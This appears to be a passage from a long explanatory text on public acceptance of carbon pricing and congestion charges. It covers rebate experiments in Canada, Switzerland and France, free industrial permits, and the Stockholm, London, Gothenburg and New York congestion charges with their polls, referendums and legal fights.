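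Canadians never agreed on whether the charge made them poorer. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge*, from October 2024, counted only taxes and rebates and found that the average household in every covered province would receive more in rebates than it paid in 2030. Once the office added wider economic effects, such as lost employment, the average household in most income groups had a net loss. The Liberal environment minister and Poilievre both claimed victory, CTV News reported. The office's two earlier reports had mistakenly included the effects of industrial carbon pricing, but Global News quoted its head as saying that the correction left the overall picture unchanged. Neither side stressed that the report compared the charge with no charge at all, although another policy to cut the same emissions would also have had costs.

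### Whether rebates win support

Many economists have hoped that people who receive regular payments from a carbon tax will come to defend it. Four political scientists tested this by surveying the same Canadians five times between February 2019, before the charge took effect, and May 2020. Of the 3,313 people who answered the first survey, 899 completed all five. Residents of Ontario and Saskatchewan both received rebates. Support for carbon pricing in Ontario ended within two percentage points of where it began, while support in Saskatchewan rose by five points, but only to 32 percent.

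Just after the first rebates, only 55 percent of respondents in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan knew that they had received one. Respondents also underestimated the average amount, at C$149 instead of C$217 in Ontario and C$268 instead of C$444 in Saskatchewan.

The researchers then showed half of the participants in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked, but support did not change. Those who saw the figure became less likely to believe that the rebate covered what they paid, although officials estimated at the time that 80 percent of households gained. This shift was concentrated among Conservative supporters. Party loyalty predicted opinion much better than money did. In the last survey, 81 percent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 13 percent of Conservative supporters.

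The researchers found even less awareness in Switzerland, which had paid rebates for over a decade. Every resident received 5.35 francs a month as a discount on health insurance, but in a survey of 1,050 people only 12 percent knew that the tax money went back to the public. The researchers asked half of the respondents to fetch their insurance papers and showed them where the discount appeared. This modestly raised support for the existing tax but did not raise support for increasing it, even slightly. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

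These experiments test the effect of telling people about a rebate, not the effect of paying one. Both countries also delivered the money in ways that were easy to miss. Canada made its rebate more visible in 2022 by switching to separate quarterly payments. That was not enough to save the charge while its rate was also rising, and it ended less than three years later.

### One household's gain, and what people believed

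In February and March 2019, soon after the Yellow Vests protests began, Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 people in France about a similar proposal. The sample matched the population in age, education, region and other respects. The proposal was an additional carbon tax of €50 a ton, with all the revenue going back to adults in equal payments of €110 a year. It would raise the price of gasoline by 11 cents a liter and the price of heating gas by 13 percent.

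Consider a couple who buy 900 liters of gasoline a year and spend €700 on gas heating.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of gasoline (900 × €0.11) | €99 |
| Extra cost of heating (13% of €700) | €91 |
| Total tax paid | €190 |
| Payments received (2 × €110) | €220 |
| **Net gain** | **€30** |

The couple would gain more if they drove less or turned down the heating. Their €30 is close to the average gain that Douenne and Fabre calculated from official household data, €36 for a couple. On average, respondents estimated a loss equivalent to about €134 for a couple. Although 70 percent of households would have gained, only 14 percent of respondents expected to, and 10 percent approved of the proposal.

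A couple like this might understandably expect to lose. They would pay the tax every time they bought gas, and could not tell it apart from a rise in the price of oil. For the payment, they would have to rely on a government that had raised the same tax for four years and kept most of the proceeds. Respondents estimated fairly accurately how people react to prices, so ignorance of those reactions does not explain the mistake.

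Better information persuaded few people that they would gain from the tax. Douenne and Fabre used each respondent's home, heating and driving to predict whether the household would gain or lose, and told respondents that such predictions were right five times out of six. Only 12 percent of those who would gain but expected to lose changed their minds. Respondents readily accepted that they would lose but tended to dismiss news that they would gain, especially if they already opposed the tax.

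Beliefs still affected support. Douenne and Fabre tested this by proposing versions of the plan that paid only people below an income limit, and varying the limit at random. Of two people with the same income, one might therefore be offered a payment and the other not. In one version, 43 percent of those eligible for the payment accepted the plan, compared with 36 percent of those who were not. From comparisons like this, Douenne and Fabre later estimated that people who became convinced they would gain would be 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, but hardly anyone became convinced.

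Some of the skepticism was reasonable. Only 17 percent of respondents thought the tax would be effective against pollution and climate change, and by Douenne and Fabre's calculation it would have cut French emissions by just 0.8 percent a year. Douenne also notes that some households depend much more on cars or heating fuel than others with the same income. An equal payment leaves heavy users worse off even if poorer people gain on average. The timing of the survey also matters, because polls before and after the protests found about half the population willing to accept some increase in the carbon tax.

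### Free permits and exemptions

Rebates do nothing for the companies that lose most from a carbon price. Governments usually give these companies exemptions, lower rates or free permits, in effect paying opponents to accept the policy, as they have paid workers who lose their jobs to imports. There is also an economic case for this, because a steelmaker that competes with foreign mills cannot easily raise its prices, and if production moves abroad, the emissions move with it.

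Compensating a company with a tax exemption removes its reason to cut emissions, but giving it free permits does not, because it still earns the market price for each ton it avoids.

Canada's carbon pricing system for industry works similarly to free permits. Each plant pays only for emissions above a benchmark for its output, and earns credits it can sell if it emits less. Suppose the benchmark for cement is 0.7 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of cement and a plant emits 0.8. At C$95 per ton of carbon dioxide, the plant pays C$9.50 per ton of cement, compared with C$76 under an ordinary carbon tax. It still saves C$95 for each ton of emissions it avoids. The drawbacks are that the government raises little money and cement stays cheap, so builders have less reason to use other materials.

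Compensating industry does not guarantee that a policy will last. Australia gave its most exposed industries free permits for about 94.5 percent of a typical producer's emissions, but much of industry still favored repeal. Companies there received permits year by year and could not save them, so they held no lasting asset that repeal would destroy. In France, the Constitutional Council struck down an earlier carbon tax in December 2009, before it took effect, because the law exempted most industrial emissions. The council held that this treated taxpayers unequally.

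Canada's industrial carbon pricing outlasted the consumer charge and mattered more for the climate. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2025) expected it to deliver most of the emissions cuts from Canadian carbon pricing, and cited government estimates that these cuts cost significantly less than those from the consumer charge. It was also less visible to drivers, who never saw it on a receipt. Douenne and Fabre found that French respondents preferred regulations and subsidies to taxes, and attribute this to the lower visibility of those policies' costs.

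Industrial pricing has nevertheless weakened. Alberta froze its price at C$95 in May 2025. A year later, the federal government and Alberta agreed on a price of C$115 for 2030 instead of the C$170 envisaged in federal law, and the law firm Blakes reports that the new schedule will apply across Canada. The Canadian Climate Institute concluded that the wider energy deal would do little to reduce emissions (The Canadian Press, *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions*, 2026). In November 2026, Ontario moved to cut its own industrial carbon charges two weeks after large electricity users warned of a steep rise in their rates. Findlay (2026), in *SCOOP*, called the move a C$800 million retreat and said industry wanted much more.

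The Alberta agreement contains an unusual protection against repeal. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada sets a minimum credit price of C$60 in 2030, rising to C$110 in 2040. The two governments will also offer investors contracts that pay the difference if credits sell for less than an agreed price. They will split the cost equally, up to C$600 million each, but a government that abandons its commitments becomes liable for the full cost. The contracts cover up to 75 million tons, so the combined maximum of C$1.2 billion comes to C$16 a ton, which is modest protection for a plant that will operate for decades.

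### Subsidies before taxes

Another strategy is to create supporters before charging a high carbon price. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short*, Jesse Jenkins argues that rebates are a poor way to build a coalition. Households might prefer to avoid the higher prices altogether, and if the government returns all the money, none is left for groups that could organize to defend the tax. He proposes starting at only $10 a ton in the United States, which would add 9 cents to a gallon of gasoline and raise $40 billion to $50 billion a year. Most of that would subsidize clean energy, vehicles and public transportation.

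Jenkins draws on articles from 2015 and 2017 in which the political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues developed the idea of policy sequencing, where each step makes the next one easier to pass. A government first subsidizes a clean industry. As the industry grows, its owners, workers and suppliers gain an interest in stricter rules for their polluting competitors. The industry's costs also fall with experience, so a later carbon price does less harm to consumers, who by then have a cheaper alternative.

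Economists reply that the early steps are expensive. Researchers estimated that German solar subsidies cut emissions at a cost of about €500 a ton, so the same money would have paid for ten times the reduction at €50 a ton. Subsidies also reward only the technologies officials choose and give people no reason to use less energy. While a government waits to introduce an adequate carbon price, companies keep building plants that will emit for decades. Subsidized firms may also lobby for more subsidies instead of a tax.

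Jenkins accepts that subsidies have a hidden cost but argues that they can still make society better off where the carbon price is well below the harm from emissions, as it is almost everywhere. Later research also makes the German program look better than the €500 figure alone does, because the program helped lower solar panel prices worldwide.

Recent American experience is harder to explain with this theory. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 heavily subsidized clean energy, and much of the investment went to Republican districts. Some House Republicans asked their leaders to preserve the tax credits. In July 2025, most of them voted for a law that ended the credits for electric cars within months and those for new wind and solar projects within a few years. Three years may have been too short for the new industries to gain enough political influence, but a subsidy meant to prepare the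 way for a carbon price must survive the next change of government.

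## Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm began charging drivers for crossing the inner-city boundary in January 2006, first in a seven-month trial and then permanently from August 2007. Support for the charge rose from about a third of residents with an opinion just before the trial to more than two-thirds by 2011. Within ten months of the charge's start, the parties that had fought it agreed to keep it, whereas Canada's main opposition party still wanted to end the consumer carbon charge after six years.

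### How the Green Party got a trial

Economists and transport planners had long recommended road pricing in Stockholm. In the early 1990s several large parties agreed on a ring of tolls to help pay for new roads, but the agreement had collapsed by 1997 (Hårsman and Quigley, 2010, *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*). By then environmentalists had taken up the idea as a way to reduce car traffic. Eliasson (2014) argues in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that this gave road pricing its first committed supporters. Far more voters cared about the environment than about whether the city used its road space efficiently.

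Before the 2002 election, the Conservatives accused the Social Democrats of secretly planning road tolls. Annika Billström, the Social Democrats' candidate for mayor, promised that Stockholm would have none during the next term. Her party won both the city and national elections but needed the Greens' support to govern the country. The Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in Stockholm, lasting several years, and the Social Democrats agreed. Davis and Rader Olsson (2016), in *Congestion Pricing in Stockholm*, report a widespread view among their interviewees that Prime Minister Göran Persson more or less ordered Billström to go along. The Greens had only 17 seats in parliament, but because their votes decided who governed, they got a policy that most voters disliked. Australia's Greens later got a carbon price in much the same way.

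The national government paid for the trial, which cost SEK 1.9 billion, or about $280 million at the time. Lawsuits delayed the start and shortened the planned trial to seven months. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, and the motorists' association Motormännen collected 32,000 signatures for a vote in September 2003. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed a referendum because it would let people reject the charge and still vote for the party. But Billström and her allies scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial. The head of the office that ran the trial later said that local Social Democrats had still seen the trial as "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide." Eliasson considers it crucial that the vote came after the trial, and the polls support him, because a vote in late 2005 would almost certainly have gone against the charge.

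### The cordon and its prices

Eighteen charging points on the main roads formed a cordon around the inner city. Electronic tags and cameras identified each vehicle, so drivers didn't have to stop to pay. They were charged for every crossing, in either direction, at a price that depended on the time of day. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) gives the original rates.

| Time of crossing (weekdays) | Charge |
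|---|---|
| 7:30–8:30 and 16:00–17:30 | SEK 20 |
| The half hour before and after each of these peaks | SEK 15 |
| Other times between 6:30 and 18:30 | SEK 10 |

A commuter who drove in at 8:00 and out at 17:00 paid SEK 40, or about $6, and no vehicle paid more than SEK 60 a day. Crossings were free at night, on weekends and on public holidays. The charge did not apply to buses, foreign cars, cars that could run on alternative fuels or, during the trial, taxis.

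Drivers also paid nothing on the Essinge bypass, a motorway past the inner city. It was already badly congested, which was a good reason to charge for it, but the city left it out because the surrounding municipalities objected so strongly. To make the system easy to understand, the designers charged the same prices at every charging point and the same rate in the morning and afternoon peaks. More varied prices would probably have reduced congestion further.

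The city designed the charge, but Parliament had to impose it as a national tax. The constitution at the time allowed a tax but not a fee for using an existing road, and a municipality could tax only its own residents. The revenue therefore went to the national treasury. The government promised to return it to the Stockholm region, but the region had no legal claim to it. Many local politicians later said they had opposed the charge mainly because it was unclear who would control it and its revenue.

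### Traffic with the charge on, off and on again

The trial ran from January 3 to July 31, 2006. The charge then stopped for just over a year, which makes the evidence of its effect unusually good. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) compares traffic across the cordon with traffic in the same months of 2005.

| Period | Charge | Change in traffic from 2005 |
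|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | On | −28% |
| March–June 2006 | On | −21% |
| August 2006–July 2007 | Off | Roughly −5% to −10% |
| August–December 2007 | On | −19% |
| 2011 | On | −20% |

Drivers overreacted at first, and the reduction in traffic then settled at around 22 percent, by Eliasson's estimate. When the charge stopped, most of the traffic returned immediately, and when the charge resumed, traffic fell again. A change in fuel prices or the economy might explain one of these shifts but hardly all three. Some traffic did not return when the charge stopped, probably because the trial led some drivers to find alternatives they preferred. Börjesson and colleagues found that the effect lasted, estimating a reduction of 21.4 percent in 2006 and 22.3 percent in 2011 after adjusting for changes in employment, fuel prices and car ownership.

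Delays fell by more than traffic did. On the main roads into and out of the center, the time lost to congestion fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon peak. A queue grows whenever more cars arrive at a bottleneck than can pass through it, so removing a fifth of the cars can cut waiting time by much more than a fifth. Shorter queues also helped drivers who never crossed the cordon, because the old queues had blocked junctions farther out.

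About 24 percent of car commuting trips across the cordon disappeared, nearly all because commuters switched to public transportation. Shoppers and other private drivers went elsewhere or made fewer trips, and delivery firms combined their rounds. The city had added bus services for the trial, but Eliasson attributes almost none of the drop in traffic to them. Traffic on the free bypass changed little.

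By a rough calculation, the time many drivers saved was still worth less to them than the charge. Before the trial, a drive on the main roads that would take 10 minutes without traffic typically took about 30. Cutting the 20-minute delay by a third to a half saves 7 to 10 minutes. In a shorter version of their study, Hårsman and Quigley estimated from the referendum results that voters valued an hour of travel time at SEK 53 to 69. A typical driver therefore paid SEK 20 at the peak to save time worth about SEK 6 to 12. Bus passengers and people with urgent journeys gained overall.

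Society as a whole can still gain, because the driver's SEK 20 goes to the treasury. Davis and Rader Olsson cite an estimate that the charge produced a net benefit of over SEK 700 million a year, mostly in time saved. Economists usually conclude that a congestion charge will win a majority only if the government spends the revenue on something drivers value. During the trial, support rose even though almost none of the revenue went to motorists.

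### Opinion and the referendum

Researchers surveyed residents six times between 2004 and 2011 and asked how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The table leaves out undecided respondents and also includes the referendum result and a later poll that Eliasson reports.

| Date | In favor |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
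| September 2006, city referendum | 53% |
| December 2007 | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |
| Late 2013 | 72% |

Accounts of the case put support before the trial at either 34 or 43 percent, partly because pollsters asked two different questions. The share who would have voted for a permanent charge fell from 43 percent in 2004 to 34 percent in late 2005. At about that time, 43 percent of adults in the region supported holding the trial, according to Hårsman and Quigley. That share had been 52 percent a year earlier and rose to 54 percent during the trial. Support for a permanent charge also recovered once the trial was under way.

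In the September referendum, 53 percent of valid votes in the city were in favor of the charge. It had stopped at the end of July, and traffic had returned for several weeks before the vote. Supporters therefore had to vote to bring the charge back, whereas voters in Washington State could later keep their carbon price by voting no.

Fourteen of the 25 surrounding municipalities held their own votes. Adding those votes to the city's gives a majority against the charge. This total overstates the region's opposition, because the suburbs that voted had center-right majorities and polls had already shown that most of their residents were opposed. Those suburbs also worded the question differently. But counting only the city's vote favored the charge. The city had about two-fifths of the region's population, while people from outside it paid roughly half of the charges in later years. A region-wide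 vote could have gone either way, since the 53 percent in the April survey came from the entire county.

Hårsman and Quigley compared each area's results with the time and money its residents had gained or lost. They estimated that a 10 percent cut in commuting time raised support by about two percentage points, while a 10 percent rise in commuting costs lowered it by about four. Support was much lower in areas that voted for the center-right parties, though some people may have chosen those parties because they opposed the charge. People living inside the cordon supported the charge more than others did. Eliasson notes that they paid more on average and saved less time, so quieter and cleaner streets may have mattered to them.

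The politicians who had introduced the charge still lost power on the same day. The Alliance, a group of four center-right parties that opposed the charge, won in both the city and the country. Its share of the city vote rose from 47.5 to 53.8 percent, and Billström left politics.

### Why people changed their minds

Eliasson discusses several possible reasons for the rise in support. The benefits may have been larger than people expected, or the costs smaller. People may accept what already exists. Or the debate may have changed, so people came to judge the charge as a different kind of policy.

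The number of people who thought the charge reduced congestion did not grow nearly enough to explain the rise in support, though commentators most often credit the visible drop in traffic. These people were more likely to support the charge in every survey, but between 2006 and 2007 support rose by 12 points while belief in the benefits stayed flat. By 2011 that belief had fallen back to about its 2004 level, yet support remained high. Support also rose within groups that held the same view of the benefits. It went from a low of 63 percent to 90 percent among those who saw large benefits, and more than tripled even among those who saw no effect.

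The charge was less disruptive than many had feared. Trains did not become much more crowded, the technology worked, and drivers adapted so easily that many hardly noticed. Survey answers implied that people had cut their car trips across the cordon by 5 to 10 percent, but private trips had actually fallen by about 30 percent. Relief may help explain why support among car owners who often paid rose from 15 to 53 percent. It is a poor explanation for the change in support among people without cars, who had no charge to fear. Support fell before the trial and rose afterward in every group, and the fall was steepest among people who did not expect to pay.

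Acceptance of the status quo fits the later rise better, because it could affect everyone. Before the charge, people may have seen mainly a new cost, but once it was in place, abolishing it would have meant losing the faster journeys. Eliasson also cites a comparison with Helsinki and Lyon, where people held similar views on the environment and other relevant matters but were much less favorable to congestion charges. The only factor that could explain the difference was that Stockholm already had a charge. But a preference for the status quo does not explain why support fell during 2005, when nothing on the roads had changed. This series of surveys has no data on support from the year when the charge was off, which would have been a useful test.

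Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. People with no settled view of a new policy tend to judge it by a familiar one that seems similar. Some compared the congestion charge to environmental measures, and others to taxes or restrictions on their freedom to travel. After 2002 the dispute became a moral one about cars and Billström's broken promise, which may have put off even people who would never pay the charge. Between late 2005 and the spring of 2006, the share of newspaper articles on the subject that were negative fell from 39 to 22 percent, while the positive share rose from 3 to 42 percent. The referendum then gave the charge democratic legitimacy, and the parties began to discuss it as an ordinary way to manage traffic and raise money.

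This account fits both the fall and the rise in support, including among people whom the charge hardly affected. But Eliasson admits that it is partly speculative, and the surveys did not include a question about what people compared the charge with. The data provide stronger evidence against personal gains and beliefs about traffic as the main causes than for any alternative. They also somewhat overstate the jump in support after the referendum, because the 2007 survey covered only the city, where support usually ran about three points higher than in the county. The comparable rise was closer to 9 points than 12.

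Stockholm's charge therefore resembles the reforms in Fernandez and Rodrik's theory that people reject in advance and keep once enacted. However, people did not come to support it because they discovered that they personally gained. Many did not remember changing their minds. In 2006, 29 percent of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in 2007 only 13 percent said they had become more positive in 2006.

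### The deal over revenue and roads

The referendum was only advisory, so the Alliance had to decide whether to keep a charge it had campaigned against. It had promised to respect the city's vote, but many of its supporters lived in suburbs that had voted no. On October 1, 2006, the leaders of its four parties announced in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that they would make the charge permanent and use the revenue to help pay for new roads.

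The government appointed Carl Cederschiöld, a former Conservative mayor of Stockholm, to negotiate the details with the region's municipalities. Politicians there had feared that the national government would cut its transportation grants to Stockholm because of the charge, leaving the region no better off. Cederschiöld negotiated behind closed doors so that local politicians could consider compromises without committing themselves in public. The agreement, reached in late 2007, reserved the revenue for a new western bypass and combined it with a large national contribution to roads and railways.

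Eliasson puts the whole package at about €10 billion over ten years. In its first years the charge raised a little over SEK 800 million a year, or about €80 million. At that rate, ten years of revenue would cover about 8 percent of the package. Regional politicians valued the charge more for the national money that came with it than for the money it raised. Gothenburg's politicians soon sought a similar bargain.

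The bargain gave parties with opposite aims a reason to keep the charge. The Greens had hoped that less traffic would make new motorways unnecessary, and the charge was now helping to pay for one, but they still supported it because it reduced traffic. The center-right parties wanted the investment. Canada returned most of its carbon revenue to millions of households, many of which did not notice, whereas Stockholm's revenue supported projects that local politicians had negotiated for and would have had to defend if anyone proposed repeal.

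The roads' effect on public opinion is much less clear than their effect on politicians. Eliasson thinks that spending the money on a motorway reassured drivers that the charge was not an attack on them. Börjesson and colleagues think it probably made motorists more accepting of the charge, but they note that nobody had studied the question. Support rose by 19 points before the deal, so the roads cannot explain the first and larger part of the change.

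In 2013 the center-right parties agreed to raise the charge and extend it, partly to pay for new metro lines. The left-wing and Green opposition complained only that the increase was too small and too late. By January 2016 the highest price for a crossing had risen from SEK 20 to SEK 35 and the daily maximum from SEK 60 to SEK 105. The charge now also applied on the Essinge bypass.

*Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a paper published by the OECD, reports that support then declined slightly after Sweden revised its systems. The most likely reason is that the revision raised the peak price by 75 percent and began charging bypass drivers, who had previously paid nothing. People who had grown used to the original charge did not necessarily accept a higher one. Even so, a slight decline from 72 percent would leave a large majority in favor.

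## Congestion charges in other cities

Stockholm's voters voted on a congestion charge after living with it for seven months. Edinburgh and Manchester held referendums before any charge began, and roughly three-quarters of voters said no. London, Gothenburg and New York started charging without holding a referendum first, and drivers in all three still pay. Support rose in all three after charging began, but in Gothenburg it did not rise enough to win a later vote, and in New York it is still unclear whether a majority supports the toll.

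### Voting before and after

Edinburgh's council proposed charging drivers £2 a day to cross either of two cordons, one around the city center and one near the edge of the city. It planned to spend the money on public transportation. In a postal referendum in February 2005, 74 percent of voters rejected the plan, and the council dropped it.

The national government offered Greater Manchester a more generous deal, with about £1.5 billion for trams, trains and buses if the area introduced a peak-hour charge of up to £5 a day. Most of the improvements would have come before charging was due to begin in 2013. In December 2008, 79 percent of voters rejected the plan, including a majority in each of the ten boroughs. Like the Washington voters who rejected Initiative 1631, they seem to have given little weight to promised spending.

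A trial might not have saved either plan. Even if support had risen by 19 percentage points, as it did in Stockholm, the yes vote would have reached only about 45 percent in Edinburgh and 40 percent in Manchester.

London introduced its congestion charge without a referendum. Ken Livingstone promised the charge when he ran for mayor in 2000, and the office gave him the power to impose it. Drivers began paying £5 a day in February 2003. Surveys by the city's transport agency found that support rose from about 40 percent beforehand to 57 percent a month after the charge began. Fewer than half of Londoners had expected it to reduce traffic, but 75 percent then said it was working.

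Experience with the congestion charge did not win over everyone in London. Livingstone extended the zone westward in 2007. After the extension had been running for more than a year, his successor, Boris Johnson, asked the public whether to keep it. The respondents were not a random sample, but 67 percent of them wanted it removed, and Johnson removed it.

### Gothenburg's referendum

Gothenburg began charging in January 2013. The city had little congestion, and its politicians mainly wanted the money. The charge was to provide about SEK 14 billion of a SEK 34 billion package of roads and public transportation, including a rail tunnel under the city center. The national government would pay about half of the total. Traffic across the cordon fell by roughly a tenth during charging hours.

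In Gothenburg, a local newspaper collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the congestion charge, and in September 2014, 57 percent voted against it. Being an existing policy was an advantage in Washington's 2024 vote, but it was not enough to win the Gothenburg referendum.

Gothenburg's city council kept the charge anyway. The referendum was only advisory, and the main parties of both left and right had agreed to the package. Without the charge, they would have had to find SEK 14 billion elsewhere or give up projects, and would have risked losing the national contribution. A party founded to fight the charge had far too few council seats to change the result. Eliasson argues that public support is neither necessary nor sufficient for political support, and Gothenburg is a clear case where it was not necessary.

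Even so, surveys from before and after the charge began showed support rising, though it was below half at the time of the referendum. Eliasson and two colleagues found that, as in Stockholm, a preference for existing arrangements fit the data better than self-interest or new beliefs about the charge's effects, neither of which explained the rise.

### Who could stop New York's toll

In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey first proposed charging drivers in Manhattan. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, and New York withdrew another in 1987 (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*). The City Council later approved Mayor Michael Bloomberg's plan for an $8 charge, and the federal government offered $354 million for it and related projects. But the plan also needed approval from the State Assembly, where many members represented drivers from the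 outer boroughs and suburbs.

| Stage | Who could stop the toll | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | State Assembly | Its leaders let the plan die without a vote |
| 2019 | Governor and legislature | Passed a toll to pay for public transportation |
| 2019–2024 | Federal government, which had to approve the toll | Delayed it under Trump, approved it under Biden |
| June 2024 | Governor | Paused it, then restarted it after the election |
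| Since February 2025 | Federal government | Withdrew its approval, but a judge ruled this unlawful |
| At any time | Legislature | Has not repealed the law, which would mean finding other money |

Voters were never on this list, because New York State has no procedure for citizens to put a law on the ballot.

By 2019 the subway was in poor condition, and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs it, needed billions of dollars. Governor Andrew Cuomo pushed the toll through the legislature. *Using LDA and LSTM Models to Study Public Opinions and Critical Groups* (2020), a study of the New York debate since 2007, attributes the approval to the MTA's need for money, agreement between the mayor and the governor, broader support and weaker resistance from interest groups. In January 2019, 52 percent of state residents favored the idea, according to Streetsblog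 NYC's *Poll* (2019). The law also left the price and starting date to the MTA, as a lawyer for the toll's supporters later told Newsday. Legislators could therefore vote for the revenue without voting for a particular toll.

That lawyer said the MTA had spent half a billion dollars on preparations by June 2024, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused the toll indefinitely. The toll would have charged most drivers $15 starting June 30. Hochul had spoken at a rally for it six months earlier (Trotter, 2026, *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*). But an election was approaching, and suburban and outer-borough Democratic leaders were worried, according to The Regulatory Review's *Tolls, Tradeoffs, and Interstate Commerce* (2025). Voters approved of the pause by 45 to 23 percent (Brachfeld, 2024, *Congestion pricing*).

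Hochul could delay the toll but not repeal the law behind it. She lobbied legislators for a replacement tax, but they did not pass one. Environmental and transit groups sued, arguing that she had no authority to pause the toll. In September a judge let their cases proceed, as ABC News' *NY judge denies governor's bid to toss lawsuits* describes. Days after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, Hochul revived the toll at $9. It began on January 5, 2025, two weeks before Trump took office.

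### The federal attempt to end it

In February 2025 Trump's transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew federal approval for New York's congestion toll. He later threatened to withhold highway money unless New York turned off its toll cameras. The MTA kept them on and sued. Judge Lewis Liman, a Trump appointee, blocked the threats in May 2025 and ruled for the MTA in March 2026. Streetsblog NYC's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Can't Kill Congestion Pricing* (2026) quotes his finding that a transportation secretary has no "inherent unilateral ability" to end an approved project. Duffy could end the toll only under the terms of the federal agreement with the MTA, which left the decision to New York. CBS News noted that Liman left room for future attempts.

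The federal government appealed in June 2026, and the appeal was still pending in November. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon 2026) describes the government's two main arguments. The first is that the dispute concerns a contract and belongs in a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims. The second is that an agency can always reconsider an approval it has given. If the appeals court accepts the second argument, a change of president could threaten any toll that depends on a similar approval.

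In July 2026 a federal appeals court also rejected a challenge by two suburban counties, which had claimed that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*).

On November 18, the Trump administration offered large cities $100 million in grants for measures that include congestion pricing, while its appeal was still pending. Nessen (2026) reports in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* that the Department of Transportation did not explain the change. The MTA's chair, Janno Lieber, told an audience that day that the long federal review under Biden had helped protect the toll from Trump's legal attacks. The review had also delayed the toll and given Hochul time to pause it.

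### Traffic and revenue

Car drivers pay $9 once a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times, and 75 percent less at night. Through traffic on two highways along the rivers is exempt. According to the MTA's count, traffic is down 15 percent.

Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities, to estimate what would have happened without the toll. Average speeds in the zone rose by 11 percent. The gain fell from 15 percent in the first four months to 10 percent after that, probably because some drivers returned when they learned the roads were faster. The researchers found no detectable effect on fine-particle pollution, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of pedestrians. For fine particles, the comparison does not support Lieber's claim of documented improvements in air quality.

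SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that, among simpler measures of speed, the city's indicator for yellow taxis had fallen while the state's before-and-after figures had risen. Neither shows what speeds would have been without the toll, so the comparison with other cities is better evidence of its effect.

Even so, most of the benefit is hard to notice. Trips into the zone became 3.7 percent faster and trips out of it 6.2 percent faster. A commuter who used to drive an hour each way saves between five and six minutes a day for $9, which is worthwhile only to someone who values an hour at almost $100 or more. Trips entirely outside the zone sped up by 0.4 to 1.9 percent, or 7 to 34 seconds on a half-hour drive, at no charge. Cook and colleagues find that these trips account for most of the total effect on drivers' welfare because there are so many of them. There is little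 sign that traffic got worse just outside the zone, though most economists in one survey before the launch were unsure whether it would.

New York's congestion toll raised $500 million in 2025, according to *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026). West Side Spirit's *Congestion Pricing Stays* reports that the MTA plans to borrow up to $15 billion against the revenue and has already begun spending some of it on the transit system. As in Gothenburg, any politician who ends the charge will have to replace the funding.

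### New York's polls

Siena College polled voters across the state before and after the congestion charge launched. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024) reported the low point in support, and the site's *Siena Poll* (2025) and *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) covered the recovery. Siena College (2025) published the June result.

| Date | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 22% | 59% |
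| December 2024 | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 33% | 40% |
| May 2025 | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | 37% | 44% |

Support was higher in the city. It rose from 32 percent in December to 42 percent in March, when 35 percent were against.

Part of this improvement may come from a change in Siena's question. In August 2024 Siena asked whether to start the toll at once or stop it for good, and in March 2025 it asked whether the toll should stay or Trump should end it. That month Quinnipiac University (2025) asked city voters directly about the toll and found 54 percent opposed and 41 percent in favor, yet the same voters disapproved of Trump's attempt to end it by 49 to 45 percent. Some people who disliked the toll evidently disliked Trump's intervention more, an advantage that Stockholm's charge did not have.

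More recent evidence is favorable but limited. *Congestion Pricing*, an article by Acadia Center, an environmental group that supports the toll, cites a poll taken after the first year in which 57 percent of city residents wanted to keep it. Statewide support in mid-2025 was still well below the 52 percent of January 2019, when the toll was only an idea.

### What voters fail to foresee

A driver can easily work out the cost of a toll, but its benefit depends on how other drivers respond. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster tested whether voters overlook such responses. Participants played a game in pairs and voted on whether to change its rules. In the illustrative payoffs below, the new rules tax cooperation by 1 and selfish play by 4.

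| | Original game | With the taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| One cooperates, one is selfish | 3 and 11 | 2 and 7 |
| Both are selfish | 5 each | 1 each |

The taxes lower every payoff, but both players end up better off because the taxes change how they play. In the original game, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, and both end up with 5. With the taxes, each does better by cooperating, and both get 8. The change looks bad to anyone who assumes that people will go on playing as before.

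A majority of participants voted against changes of this kind. They also tended to support the reverse, a change that raised every payoff but tempted people into selfish play that left them worse off. Participants underestimated how much the new rules would change other people's behavior, and the researchers showed that these mistaken beliefs affected the votes.

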